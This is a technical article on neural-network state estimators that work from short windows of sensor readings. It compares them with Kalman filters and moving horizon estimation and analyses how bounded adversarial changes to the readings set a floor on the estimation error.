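# Neural state estimators that use short measurement histories, and their vulnerability to adversarial measurement changes

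## States, sensor readings and adversarial changes

State estimation means working out the condition of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, from sensor data that show only part of it. For example, a position sensor does not measure speed, and the electronics in a battery pack measure voltage and current but not the charge left in the cells. Controllers usually need the missing quantities, so engineers place a program called a state estimator between the sensors and the controller. For decades, engineers based most estimators on a mathematical model of the system. Many newer ones are neural networks that estimate the state directly from the last few sensor readings. Someone who can make small, well-chosen changes to those readings can sometimes push the network's estimate far from the truth, and the controller then acts on the wrong estimate.

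### What a run of readings reveals

The state of a system is the set of quantities that determine how it will move next, given the commands it receives. Write $x_t$ for the state at time step $t$, $u_t$ for the control input (a motor command, say, or a rudder angle) and $y_t$ for the reading, meaning all the sensor values received at that step. Two functions then describe the system:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

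The dynamics $f$ advance the state by one step. The measurement function $h$ gives the reading that a perfect sensor would return in a given state. Real systems add noise to both, since gusts disturb the motion and electronics disturb the reading.

Take a cart on a straight track, with a sensor that measures its position every 0.1 s. The state is the position $p$ and the velocity $v$. With the motor off and no friction,

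$$p_{t+1} = p_t + 0.1\,v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t, \qquad y_t = p_t.$$

Suppose the sensor reads 2.00 m. The cart could be standing still or rolling in either direction at any speed, because $h$ discards the velocity. A tenth of a second later, the sensor reads 2.10 m. If the motor is off, the only state at the first reading that fits both measurements is a position of 2.00 m and a velocity of 1.0 m/s. If the motor applies a known acceleration $u_t$, it adds $0.005\,u_t$ to the displacement, and the estimator can subtract this before calculating the velocity. Two readings are enough if the sensor is perfect, but more readings help if it is noisy because the errors partly average out.

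Engineers call a system observable if a long enough run of readings, together with the known inputs, determines the state. For a linear system, where $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ and $y_t = Cx_t$, successive readings are $Cx_t$, $CAx_t$, $CA^2x_t$ and so on, so the system is observable if stacking $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on gives a matrix with linearly independent columns. For the cart, the first two rows are $(1,\ 0)$ and $(1,\ 0.1)$, which are enough to pass this test. If a speedometer replaces the position sensor, every row becomes $(0,\ 1)$, and the cart's position cannot be determined from any number of speed readings. Duan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Moving Horizon Estimators for Linear Systems with Sample Complexity Analysis*, require observability for estimating from a window (the last $N$ readings, given to the estimator together), since otherwise several states fit the same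 readings equally well. But the test only gives a yes or no, and a system can pass it and still leave the state poorly determined once the readings contain errors.

### Two classical estimators

Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, introduced the method that engineers still reach for first. The Kalman filter keeps a running estimate and a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it runs the estimate through the dynamics to get a predicted state $\hat{x}_t^-$ and the reading that ought to go with it. The difference between the actual reading and the predicted one is the residual (many texts call it the innovation), and the filter adds a weighted share of it to the prediction:

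$$\hat{x}_t = \hat{x}_t^- + K_t\,\big(y_t - h(\hat{x}_t^-)\big).$$

The weight $K_t$, called the Kalman gain, is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the sensor is noisy. Suppose the current estimate puts the cart at 2.00 m, moving at 1.0 m/s. The predicted reading is 2.10 m and the sensor returns 2.14 m, so the residual is 0.04 m. With a gain of 0.5 for position and 2 per second for velocity, the new estimate is 2.12 m and 1.08 m/s. The filter has corrected the velocity estimate even though the sensor measures only position. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* that this procedure has the smallest possible mean squared error when the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian. For nonlinear systems, the extended Kalman filter replaces $f$ and $h$ with linear approximations around the current estimate. The Apollo programme used a method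 of this kind to track its spacecraft.

Moving horizon estimation fits a whole trajectory to the window instead, and does so afresh at every step. Mobeen, Cristobal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Moving Horizon Estimation*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$J = \|x_{k-N} - \bar{x}_{k-N}\|_P^2 + \sum_{i=k-N}^{k-1}\Big[\|y_i - h(x_i)\|_R^2 + \|x_{i+1} - f(x_i,u_i)\|_Q^2\Big].$$

The terms penalise, in order, a starting point far from the earlier estimate $\bar{x}$, disagreement with the readings, and motion that violates the dynamics; $P$, $R$ and $Q$ set how heavily each counts. The optimiser can also enforce hard limits, such as the ends of the cart's track. Readings older than the window affect the result only through the first term. *Learning-based Moving Horizon Estimation through Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2021) presents this as a tractable approximation to using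 every reading, and for a linear system with Gaussian noise and no constraints the approximation is exact. A fixed window also splits a long record into separate problems that a computer can solve in parallel, as *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026) points out, whereas a Kalman filter has to process its readings in order.

### Why networks replace them

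Both methods need $f$ and $h$, which are often not known accurately. Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of a vehicle, where assuming constant velocity between readings is a crude approximation and the exact relation between the vehicle's velocity and the current in its motors is hard to write down. The noise terms represent both real randomness and the model's errors, so their true distribution is usually unknown and may be far from Gaussian. Computation can also be a problem. An extended Kalman filter must build new approximations and invert a matrix at each step, and moving horizon estimation must solve an entire optimisation problem, which can be slow for a nonlinear system. One implementation reviewed by Mobeen and colleagues, which diagnosed faults in car tyres, took 11.28 seconds to run on a desktop processor with a window of ten steps.

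A neural network avoids the explicit model. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights: it multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this through several layers. Training adjusts the weights on examples with known answers until the average error is small. In state estimation an example is a window of readings paired with the true state at its end, and the trained result is a function

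$$\hat{x}_t = F_\theta(y_{t-N+1}, \dots, y_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Once training is over the weights usually stay fixed, and each new estimate costs a predictable amount of arithmetic.

When the system model is unknown, different state trajectories can fit the same record of inputs and readings, as Duan and colleagues note. The known states used for training must therefore be measured separately, which can be slow. In a chemical reactor, a thermometer gives the temperature every second, while a concentration may need laboratory analysis that takes minutes or hours to give each value.

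Another route is to train the network to imitate a moving horizon estimator that is accurate but too slow for the job. Mobeen and colleagues describe such a network for battery charge, which ran in 0.1145 ms, against 6.9789 ms for an extended Kalman filter, and was about 1% less accurate than the estimator it copied. A network for an industrial polymerisation reactor with ten state variables took 109 inputs, which were all the past measurements that the original estimator would have used, and an attacker might alter any of them.

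Replacing a Kalman filter with a neural network has drawbacks even when nobody tampers with the sensors. An engineer can adapt a Kalman filter at once by changing a value such as the cart's mass, but a network may need retraining, and Shlezinger and colleagues add that it is difficult to get a measure of uncertainty from a network's estimates. Hybrids such as KalmanNet, which keeps the structure of the extended Kalman filter and adds a trained network, still have some of this problem. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) finds that KalmanNet's learned part remains specialised to the conditions of its training. A plain network that maps windows to states also has no prediction step and so produces no residual, which means that an operator who wants to check a reading against an expected value has to build that check separately.

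### Deliberate changes to the readings

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a network's input designed to make its output wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, where the network mislabels an altered picture that looks harmless to a person. According to IEEE's overview *Adversarial Machine Learning*, this fragility appears across many architectures and tasks. The attack happens while the network is in use and doesn't change its weights, unlike data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples.

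Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, apply the idea to state estimation. The attacker replaces the reading $y$ with $\tilde{y} = y + \Delta y$, subject to

$$\|\Delta y\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The symbol on the left denotes the largest absolute value of any entry in $\Delta y$, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget. The attacker looks for the change within that budget that brings the estimate as close as possible to a chosen false state. On the cart, a budget of 1 cm lets the attacker shift each reported position independently by up to 1 cm in either direction. If sensors use different units, a single $\varepsilon$ makes sense only after rescaling. In one example from Rober and colleagues, each reading is a runway image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers, and a budget of 0.021 on each number was enough to take a simulated taxiing aircraft off the runway. Their attacker knows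 the network's structure and weights, which is a generous assumption but a sensible one for studying the worst case.

Unlike ordinary sensor errors, adversarial changes can be tailored to the estimator. Random noise is unrelated to the estimator and makes the cart's sensor read too high about as often as too low. A fault has a physical cause and tends to persist. For example, the sensor may slip on its mount and read 3 cm high from then on, or it may freeze at one value. An attacker can choose the pattern of errors across a window that moves the estimator's output most, a pattern that noise of the same size would rarely produce by chance.

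Older engineering methods do not carry over easily to adversarial attacks. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, observe that fault detection generally computes one residual for each way the system can fail, which becomes unmanageable when an attacker may pick any combination of sensors. Stochastic methods assume that disturbances follow a probability model, which an attacker has no reason to follow. They also object to robust control because it assumes that disturbances are bounded. The same objection applies to a budget of $\varepsilon$, which is why the field uses more than one model of the attacker.

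### Small changes everywhere, or large changes in a few places

Recovering the state requires some restriction on the attacker. Ten readings of the cart give ten equations, but if the attacker can change each reading by a separate unknown amount, there are twelve unknowns (the position, the velocity and the ten changes). *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) explains in its review of attacks on sensors that extra sensors and longer windows do not help, because every new equation adds another unknown.

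The small-changes model, which Rober and colleagues use, lets the attacker alter every sensor value but caps each change at $\varepsilon$. Since any reading may be altered, looking for unaltered ones does not help. But each true value lies within $\varepsilon$ of the reported one, so the possible true inputs form a small box around the reported ones. The cap needs a justification, and Fawzi and colleagues are right that malice alone does not provide one. The justification could be a check that rejects large jumps, a physical channel that permits only weak interference, or the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed.

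The few-sensors model limits the number of sensors an attacker can control but puts no cap on how much the attacker can change their readings. Fawzi and colleagues write the reading as $y_t = Cx_t + e_t$, where an entry of $e_t$ is zero for a sensor the attacker does not control and can take any value for one the attacker does. The defender does not know which sensors the attacker controls. Fawzi and colleagues assume that this set stays the same over the window, because capturing a sensor takes much longer than producing an estimate and an attacker who has captured one is unlikely to give it up soon after.

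When an attacker controls only some of the sensors, the remaining sensors can be enough to recover the correct state, up to a point. Suppose a cart has two position sensors that disagree by a metre. Either could be wrong, and the data cannot show which. A third position sensor resolves this if only one of the three is compromised. Fawzi and colleagues prove the general version for linear systems, and it follows that no method can guarantee the correct state once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. Withstanding one compromised sensor also requires the system to remain observable after the loss of any two. A cart with one position sensor and two speedometers fails this requirement despite having three sensors, because an attacker can add a constant offset to the reported position without contradicting the speedometers. These results concern linear systems with known models and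 estimators designed to withstand such attacks. The guarantees do not carry over to a network trained on unaltered data.

An attacker can tamper with sensor readings in several ways. Spoofing feeds the sensor a false physical signal without opening the device. An attacker who compromises the communication link can instead alter the numbers sent from the sensor to the computer. Fawzi and colleagues treat this as equivalent to capturing the sensor, since the estimator receives the same data in both cases. They add that many control systems now use wireless links or connect to office networks, which gives attackers more ways in. In a replay attack, which *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) mentions among earlier work, the attacker substitutes genuine readings from an earlier time, so each value looks plausible on its own.

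Outsiders have broken into control systems. In January 2000 an attacker got into the controllers of a sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel. The Stuxnet worm later attacked Siemens industrial control software. Neither attack involved precisely computed changes to the input of a neural network, and the runway attack that Rober and colleagues report took place in a simulator.

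## How a network turns a window of readings into a state estimate

Physics determines how a system's state maps to its readings, and a network trained to estimate states approximates the inverse of that mapping.

### The observability map and its inverse

Take the state at the start of a window and let the system run. The dynamics $f$ give each later state, and $h$ gives the reading in each one. Together they make up the observability map, which sends a state to the window of readings it would produce:

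$$\mathcal{O}_N(x, u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}) = \big(h(x),\ h(f(x,u_1)),\ h(f(f(x,u_1),u_2)),\ \dots\big).$$

For the cart with its motor off and three readings, this is $\mathcal{O}_3(p,v) = (p,\ p+0.1v,\ p+0.2v)$.

An estimator has to do the reverse and compute the state from the window. *Learning Reduced Nonlinear State-Space Models* (2022) proves that if, for every sequence of inputs, no two states produce the same window, then a function exists that returns the current state from a finite run of inputs and noise-free readings. That condition is hard to check for a nonlinear system, but *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based Training of Feedforward Neural Networks* (2026) uses a local test. It forms a matrix from the derivatives of every reading in the window with respect to every state variable. If this matrix passes the column test for linear systems, states close to each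 other produce different windows. A system can pass under some inputs and fail under others. For example, suppose the cart's mass is unknown and is treated as a third state variable. The mass has no effect on the readings when the motor is off, so it can be estimated only if the motor pushes the cart.

Inverting the map gives the state at the start of the window, while a controller needs the state at the end. *SLiDE* (2026) bridges the gap by running the recovered state forward through the known inputs. For two perfect readings from the coasting cart, the whole calculation comes to $p = y_2$ and $v = 10\,(y_2 - y_1)$. Beintema, Schoukens and Toth (2022), in *Deep Subspace Encoders for Nonlinear System Identification*, call this combined function the reconstructability map. (Confusingly, they use "observability map" for the inverse.)

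With noise, a window of three readings almost never matches any state exactly. The cart's state has only two numbers, so the noise-free windows form a plane in three-dimensional space, and nearly every noisy window lies off it. The estimator therefore needs a rule for choosing a state. Least squares picks the state whose noise-free window is closest to the measured one, which for three cart readings gives $v = 5\,(y_3 - y_1)$ and $p = (-y_1 + 2y_2 + 5y_3)/6$. Beintema and colleagues instead aim for the conditional mean, the average of all the states that could have led to the window, weighted by their probability. For a nonlinear system, finding the best-fitting state requires an optimisation for each window, as in moving horizon estimation. *Continuous-time identification of dynamic state-space models by deep subspace encoding* (2022) treats this as too slow to do during training and uses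 a network to approximate the solution.

The conditional mean depends on which states are common, and a network learns this from its training data. This can matter a great deal in inertial navigation. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, so it gives the same readings in a parked train as in one moving at a steady 50 m/s. Mechanics alone therefore cannot determine velocity from any window of such readings. Yet networks estimate walking speed well from a phone in someone's pocket, because walking faster shakes the phone differently. In *TLIO*, a system for tracking people from a headset, Liu, Caruso and colleagues (2020) deliberately withhold the starting velocity from their network so that it learns only what human motion is typically like. Their examples of failure include a person side-stepping for three minutes and another rolling around on a chair, motions absent from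 the training data.

### Training

Training starts with trajectories whose true state is known. A simulator provides that state directly. For *TRACE*, an estimator for four-legged robots, Kong, Kim and Hwangbo (2026) simulate 400 robots at once in four-second runs over stairs, slopes and rough ground, while varying the friction and pushing the robots. Real recordings need a second, more accurate instrument to measure the state. For *RoNIN*, Yan, Herath and Furukawa (2019) strapped a phone with 3D tracking to each volunteer's body and let the volunteer carry another phone in any natural way. They collected 42.7 hours of inertial data from 100 people, with reference positions that drifted by less than 0.3 m in ten minutes.

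The next step is to cut the trajectories into windows. For their main network, Yan and colleagues use windows of 200 readings, each covering one second, and start a new one every ten readings, so neighbouring windows share 95% of their readings. If the test windows were chosen at random, most would have near-copies in the training set, and the test would understate the network's error. Yan and colleagues therefore kept 15 of the 100 people out of training. The network's position error was 3.54 m on new recordings of people it had trained on and 5.14 m on people it had not.

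Each window then needs a training target, normally the true state at its end, though a less direct target sometimes works better. Yan and colleagues found that velocities computed from their tracked positions were very noisy, so they trained this network on the distance covered over the whole second.

Finally, an optimiser adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error over all $M$ pairs of a window $w_i$ and a true state $x_i$:

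$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\|F_\theta(w_i) - x_i\big\|^2.$$

Training takes a small batch of windows (128 in RoNIN), computes how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Training RoNIN's main network took about 100 passes through the data, or ten hours on one graphics card.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising squared error moves the network's output towards the conditional mean. But the sum covers only windows that occurred in training, so rare kinds of window hardly affect it. The objective does not limit the network's output for windows that no training trajectory produced, which in the cart example would include those far from the plane of perfect readings. An attacker who alters readings individually can easily create such windows.

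A network can learn from the readings even if nobody has recorded the true states. Beintema and colleagues jointly train an encoder that turns a window into a state, a network for the dynamics and a network for the measurement function. They run the model forward from the encoder's state over a short stretch and penalise errors in the predicted readings. The drawback is that the state comes out in whatever coordinates training produces, which need not be metres and metres per second.

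### How long the window should be

The window must be long enough to make the state observable, which takes at least two readings for the cart. A longer window averages out more noise but also causes problems.

Using a window of readings can delay the state estimate. Fitting a straight line to the cart's positions gives the velocity at the middle of the window. With ten readings, the middle is 0.45 s in the past, so if the cart has been accelerating at 1 m/s², the estimate is 0.45 m/s too low. A network can learn to give recent readings more weight, but then it averages out less noise.

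Control inputs, such as motor commands, are another difficulty unless the estimator receives them along with the readings. Without them, a longer window does not help, because each new reading brings another unknown command, just as it can bring another unknown change from an attacker. The network has to rely on the commands that were usual in training, so its estimates can get worse if the controller changes. Kong and colleagues warn that a walking robot's estimator trained with a single controller can become tied to that controller's step timing. During simulation, they randomly rescale, offset and smooth the controller's actions, and they give the estimator the target torque of every joint.

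Longer windows also mean larger inputs. One second of data from a six-channel inertial sensor at 200 readings per second is 1,200 numbers, and the network needs enough examples to learn how to use them all.

Liu and colleagues trained versions of their network with different window lengths. Longer windows reduced the mean squared error of the individual displacement estimates, but the position error over a whole trajectory stayed about the same. The average error per window, which training tries to reduce, therefore did not reliably indicate how accurate the system's reported position would be. Longer windows overlap more, so successive errors are more alike, and errors in the same direction add up. If a system sums sixty displacements that are each wrong by 5 cm, the total is typically wrong by about 39 cm when the errors are independent, but by 3 m when they all point the same way. Liu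 and colleagues chose a one-second window.

For some quantities, no practical window is long enough. Yan and colleagues give the example of someone who has been sitting still for 30 seconds. The inertial data from those 30 seconds contain almost no information about which way the person is facing, so an estimator has to retain information from before the person sat down.

### What each design remembers

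An estimator has a strictly finite memory if its output depends only on the last $N$ readings. A false reading then has no effect once it has left the window. Other designs carry information forward from step to step, and a false reading can affect that information for much longer.

| Design | What goes in at each step | What the network learns | What carries over to later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
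| Plain or convolutional network | The last $N$ readings | The map from window to state | Nothing (strictly finite memory) |
| Imitation of moving horizon estimation | The last $N$ readings and an earlier estimate | The optimiser's solution | The earlier estimate |
| Recurrent network | The newest reading, or a short window | How to update a hidden state and read the estimate from it | The hidden state |
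| Neural Luenberger (KKL) observer | The newest reading | How to decode the state from a stable filter | The filter's contents, which fade |
| KalmanNet | The newest reading and its predicted value | The correction gain | The state estimate and a hidden state |

**Plain and convolutional networks.** A plain network treats the window as one long list, with separate weights for every entry. A convolutional network slides a small set of weights along the window, so it responds to a footstep in much the same way wherever the footstep falls in the window. Yan and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with a recurrent one. For people who were not in the training data, the position error was 5.14 m for the convolutional network that used 200 readings, 5.70 m for the one that used 253, and 5.32 m for the recurrent network, so the choice of architecture evidently made little difference. Recordings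 in the dataset average about nine minutes. Integrating the acceleration twice, with no learning, gave an error of 458 m.

A network that receives only a short window of readings can be part of a system that retains information from older ones. Yan and colleagues rotate the inertial data into a level frame before the network receives them, using the phone's own estimate of its orientation, which depends on older readings. Liu and colleagues embed their network in an extended Kalman filter, which integrates the raw inertial data and treats the network's displacement estimate as a measurement 20 times a second. The filter discards any estimate that differs too much from its own prediction. This method reduced position drift by about a third compared with summing a network's velocity estimates, as RoNIN does. However, a false reading can continue to affect the filter's estimate after it has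 left the network's one-second window.

**Imitating moving horizon estimation.** The battery-charge network described earlier copies a slow optimiser. Cao, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Primal-dual Estimator Learning*, do the same for linear systems with limits on the disturbances. Like the optimiser, their network receives the window of readings and the estimate from just before the window, through which older readings still have some influence.

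Cao and colleagues also check the network's answers, both before deployment and during operation. Before deployment, they test it on randomly drawn cases. By their formula, 1,375 successes in a row are enough to conclude with 99.9999% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of cases. During operation, a second network computes a lower bound on the cost $J$ of any solution. If the cost of the first network's solution is too far above this bound, the system runs the real optimiser instead. Neither check guarantees a correct estimate under attack. The first is valid only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases, and the second shows only that the estimate is close to what the optimiser would return for the same readings, which may themselves be false.

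**Recurrent networks.** A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state $s_t$, and updates it with each reading:

$$s_t = G_\theta(s_{t-1}, y_t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = D_\theta(s_t).$$

Two common recurrent networks, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU), use learned gates to control how much of the old hidden state to keep. In principle, a reading can affect every later estimate unless the design forces its influence to die away. How long the influence lasts also depends on how the network is run. *ALORE* (2026) describes a legged robot that pushes large objects and estimates their velocity with an LSTM. The LSTM processes only the past ten time steps, so if it resets its hidden state before each estimate, then, as in a plain network, older readings can't affect the result.

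In *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics*, Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang (2026) compared several architectures on a small dataset, including a plain network, an LSTM and a convolutional network, and a GRU did best. They trained the GRU for one robot on a single 108-second walk. Its errors looked Gaussian on that walk but not on another, particularly in the direction of travel. A Kalman filter that uses the network's velocity estimates and assumes Gaussian errors can then become overconfident and diverge.

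Some designs combine a window with a recurrent memory. Kong and colleagues' estimator processes a window of 30 readings, passes the result through a GRU and also receives its own previous estimates of velocity and tilt. When they train it in simulation, they replace those estimates with the true values plus some noise. But on the robot it uses its own outputs, so an error at one step becomes part of the input at the next.

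**Neural Luenberger observers.** These are also called KKL observers, after Kazantzis, Kravaris and Luenberger, and they split the work between a fixed filter and a learned decoder:

$$\dot{z} = Az + By, \qquad \hat{x} = T^*(z).$$

An engineer chooses the matrices $A$ and $B$ so that the filter is stable, meaning that the effect of its starting value fades over time. The network learns only $T^*$, which converts the filter's contents $z$ into a state estimate.

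The cart shows why this works. Its position $y$ feeds two filters that decay at different rates, $\dot{z}_1 = -z_1 + y$ and $\dot{z}_2 = -2z_2 + y$. Once their starting values have faded, a cart at constant velocity gives $z_1 = p - v$ and $z_2 = p/2 - v/4$, so $v = 4z_2 - 2z_1$ and $p = 4z_2 - z_1$. The velocity can be recovered because the filters lag behind the cart by different amounts, even though they never compare two separate readings.

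For a nonlinear system, the decoding is nonlinear and rarely has a formula. In *Learning-based Design of Luenberger Observers for Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, Niazi, Cao and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which a decoder exists. The system's states must stay within a bounded region, and any two different present states must have produced different readings at some point in the past. With $n_y$ sensor values and $n_x$ state variables, a filter with $n_y(2n_x+1)$ components is then enough for almost any choice of $A$ and $B$, or five components for one sensor and two state variables. To train the decoder, Niazi and colleagues simulate the system and the filter together from many starting states, after running the filter long enough for the effect of its starting value to fade. They also train a second network for the forward map $T$, from state to filter contents, and penalise violations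 of the equation that links $T$ to the dynamics to keep this network from overfitting the training samples.

The engineer sets how quickly old readings lose their influence on such an observer. In the cart's first filter, about 5% of a reading's contribution remains after three seconds. The guarantee weakens when the system has control inputs, because the readings then depend on past commands as well as on the state, and a single fixed decoder no longer works. Woelk, Morris and Tang (2026), in *Neural Luenberger state observer for nonautonomous nonlinear systems*, add an input term to the filter and learn this term and the decoder from recorded states, without a model of the system. They tested the method on two simulated chemical reactors. Because part of the filter is now learned, choosing a stable $A$ no longer ensures that the whole filter is stable.

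The trained part of KalmanNet computes only the gain $K_t$, so the prediction step still needs an approximate model of the system. As *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) describes, a recurrent network computes the gain at each step from four differences: the change since the last reading, the residual, the change between the two latest state estimates, and the size of the latest correction. Training does not require knowing the right gain, because the objective is the squared error of the corrected state and the optimiser works back through the correction formula to the network's weights.

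KalmanNet's gain depends on the readings, unlike the gain in an ordinary Kalman filter for a linear system, which depends on the noise levels. A false reading therefore changes both the residual and the weight that KalmanNet gives it. KalmanNet's results on real data have been mixed. Mehrfard and colleagues cite an evaluation on automotive radar in which it was less accurate than conventional filters and tracked vehicles unstably. Their version adds separate modules for radar, lidar and cameras, and it narrows the gap to classical filters on two driving datasets.

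### Legged robots and inertial navigation in 2026

A walking robot needs an estimate of its body's velocity to keep its balance, but none of its sensors measures this directly. The classical method calculates the velocity from the joint angles by assuming that a foot on the ground stays still, so it fails when a foot slips. *GAIT* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces that assumption with a network for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot. The network receives the last seven readings, which span about 14 milliseconds, and computes a weight for each leg and each inertial signal. A GRU then turns the weighted result into a velocity and an uncertainty, which both go to a Kalman filter. The network learned to give more weight to the feet on the ground without being given information about which feet those were.

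Seo and colleagues trained their network only on simulated trotting, then tested it on the real robot with four gaits. Its velocity error was 0.105 m/s for trotting, against 0.140 m/s for the classical filter. For the three gaits absent from its training (bounding, pacing and pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together), its error was between 0.318 and 0.363 m/s, against 0.340 to 0.425 m/s for the filter. Unfamiliarity does not explain all of this threefold increase. A copy of the network trained on bounding also did better on trotting than on bounding, probably because a trotting robot nearly always has feet firmly on the ground. When Seo and colleagues trained on all four gaits, their network no longer did better on average than other learned estimators. It also underestimated its uncertainty at first, with squared errors about five times as large as predicted, until they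 rescaled the uncertainty using real data.

Inertial networks have become much more accurate since RoNIN and TLIO. In *Self-Supervised Inertial Odometry*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested both networks on TLIO's pedestrian data and measured velocity errors of about 0.16 m/s. A newer network, which takes only a window of raw inertial readings and so has a strictly finite memory, reached 0.084 m/s when trained on true velocities.

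Qiu and colleagues then trained the same network without any true velocities. Integrating the accelerometer readings over a short window gives the change in velocity, but not the velocity itself. They penalise the network when the difference between its velocity estimates at the start and end of a window does not match that change, and when it estimates movement while the sensor is at rest. After a further round of refinement, the velocity error on the pedestrian data was 0.100 m/s. Across six datasets of people, drones and robots, the error was within 0.07 m/s of that of the network trained on true velocities. Position accuracy fell more, especially for fast drones, because a constant velocity error does not affect the changes in velocity, so training does not penalise it.

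These networks do not transfer well. When Qiu and colleagues applied a network trained on one dataset to another, its velocity error was between 1.9 and 34 times that of a network trained on the second dataset. They could not separate the effect of a different body from that of a different sensor or calibration. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² to the training data, the error rose by at most 9%, but a constant offset of only 0.1 m/s² raised it by 39%, because noise mostly averages out over a window while an offset accumulates.

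## Why small changes in readings can cause large errors in the state

When two quite different states produce almost the same readings, an attacker can make one look like the other with a small change. No estimator, hand-designed or trained, can avoid the resulting error. A neural network's estimate can also shift sharply when the readings change in ways that carry no information about the state, because its training data had no examples from which it could learn to ignore such changes. Better training can reduce this sensitivity. The unavoidable error depends on the sensors, the dynamics and how much the attacker can change the readings.

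### Different states behind the same readings

In the coasting cart example, position is read every 0.1 s, and the attacker can change each reading by up to ε = 0.05 m. If three consecutive readings are all exactly 2.00 m, the cart may be standing still. It may also be rolling forwards at 0.5 m/s through true positions of 1.95, 2.00 and 2.05 m, while the attacker adds 5 cm to the first reading and subtracts 5 cm from the last. With the opposite changes, it may be rolling backwards at 0.5 m/s. The readings fit these two velocities and every velocity in between. Any single velocity an estimator returns for this window is at least 0.5 m/s from one of the two extremes, so no estimator can guarantee a smaller error.

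Two trajectories can lead to the same altered window if they are never more than 2ε apart at a reading. At constant velocity, they can begin 2ε apart, cross, and finish 2ε apart the other way round. Over a window lasting $T$ seconds, their velocities can then differ by $4\varepsilon/T$, and the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee is half of this:

$$\text{velocity error floor} = \frac{2\varepsilon}{T}.$$

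Three readings span 0.2 s, which gives the 0.5 m/s above. Eleven readings span 1 s, which lowers the floor to 0.1 m/s. The floor depends only on the duration. A sensor that took a thousand readings in the same 0.2 s would still have a floor of 0.5 m/s, because two straight lines that are close at both ends are also close everywhere in between. The extra readings would, however, help a great deal against random noise.

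Longer windows stop helping when the motion is uncertain. Suppose gusts can accelerate the cart by an unknown amount, up to 1 m/s² in either direction. Two carts can then stay within 10 cm of each other at every reading and still end with velocities that differ by 0.9 m/s, because a relative acceleration of 2 m/s² creates that difference in the last 0.45 s. The floor on the velocity error is then about 0.45 m/s, however long the window.

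Mathematicians call this kind of worst-case problem optimal recovery. *Instances of Computational Optimal Recovery* (2020) explains that the best worst-case estimate is the centre of the smallest ball containing every state that could have produced the altered window. This point is called the Chebyshev centre, and the ball's radius is the smallest worst-case error any estimator can guarantee for that window. The centre can be hard to find. In the physical models covered by *Reduced Order Modeling and Applications to Inverse State Estimation* (2026), the possible states form such a complicated set that practical methods find only an estimate close to the best.

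The ball can also be very small. If the readings are 2.00, 2.10 and 2.00 m, the only constant-velocity motion within 5 cm of all three is a cart standing still at 2.05 m. The attacker chose a pattern that no real motion produces, which lets an ideal estimator identify the state exactly. The changes that most harm an ideal estimator look like real motion. A trained network may be less able to detect patterns that no real motion produces.

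A worst-case lower limit on error may be too pessimistic if states that produce matching measurements are rare. *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on the average error. The method takes cases that share the same noisy measurement, calculates how far apart their true answers are, and averages this distance over all the measurements. Half of that average is the lower limit for any estimation method, including a neural network of any size. An engineer can calculate it before training anything, given a model of the sensor and its noise and a way to generate cases with matching measurements. The paper demonstrates this in microscopy and satellite imaging, with noise but no attacker.

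### The smallest singular value

For a linear system without control inputs, the noise-free window is $\mathcal{O}x$, where $x$ is the state at the start of the window and $\mathcal{O}$ is the stacked matrix from the observability test. The algebra is simplest if the attacker has a limit on total energy instead of on each value. The list of changes across the window, $\delta$, then satisfies $\|\delta\|_2 \le r$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

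Two states $x$ and $x'$ can lead to the same altered window if $\mathcal{O}x + \delta = \mathcal{O}x' + \delta'$ for some permitted $\delta$ and $\delta'$. This is possible exactly when $\|\mathcal{O}(x - x')\|_2 \le 2r$. Multiplying by $\mathcal{O}$ stretches some directions more than others, and the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is the stretch in the direction that $\mathcal{O}$ stretches least. Along that direction, the two states can be as far apart as $2r/\sigma_{\min}$, so

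$$\text{state error floor} = \frac{r}{\sigma_{\min}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

Least squares reaches this floor when the attacker's changes are the only disturbance, because it undoes the stretching and so magnifies a change by at most $1/\sigma_{\min}$.

The per-value budget gives a similar result. If the window holds $M$ sensor values, a change with total energy ε is always within the per-value budget, and a change within the per-value budget has a total energy of at most $\sqrt{M}\,\varepsilon$. The floor must therefore lie between $\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sqrt{M}\,\varepsilon/\sigma_{\min}$. For the cart, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.14 with three readings and 0.93 with eleven. The limits for three readings are 0.36 and 0.62, and the exact floor for position and velocity together is 0.50. (These numbers combine metres with metres per second, so an engineer should first scale each quantity by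 the size of error that matters.)

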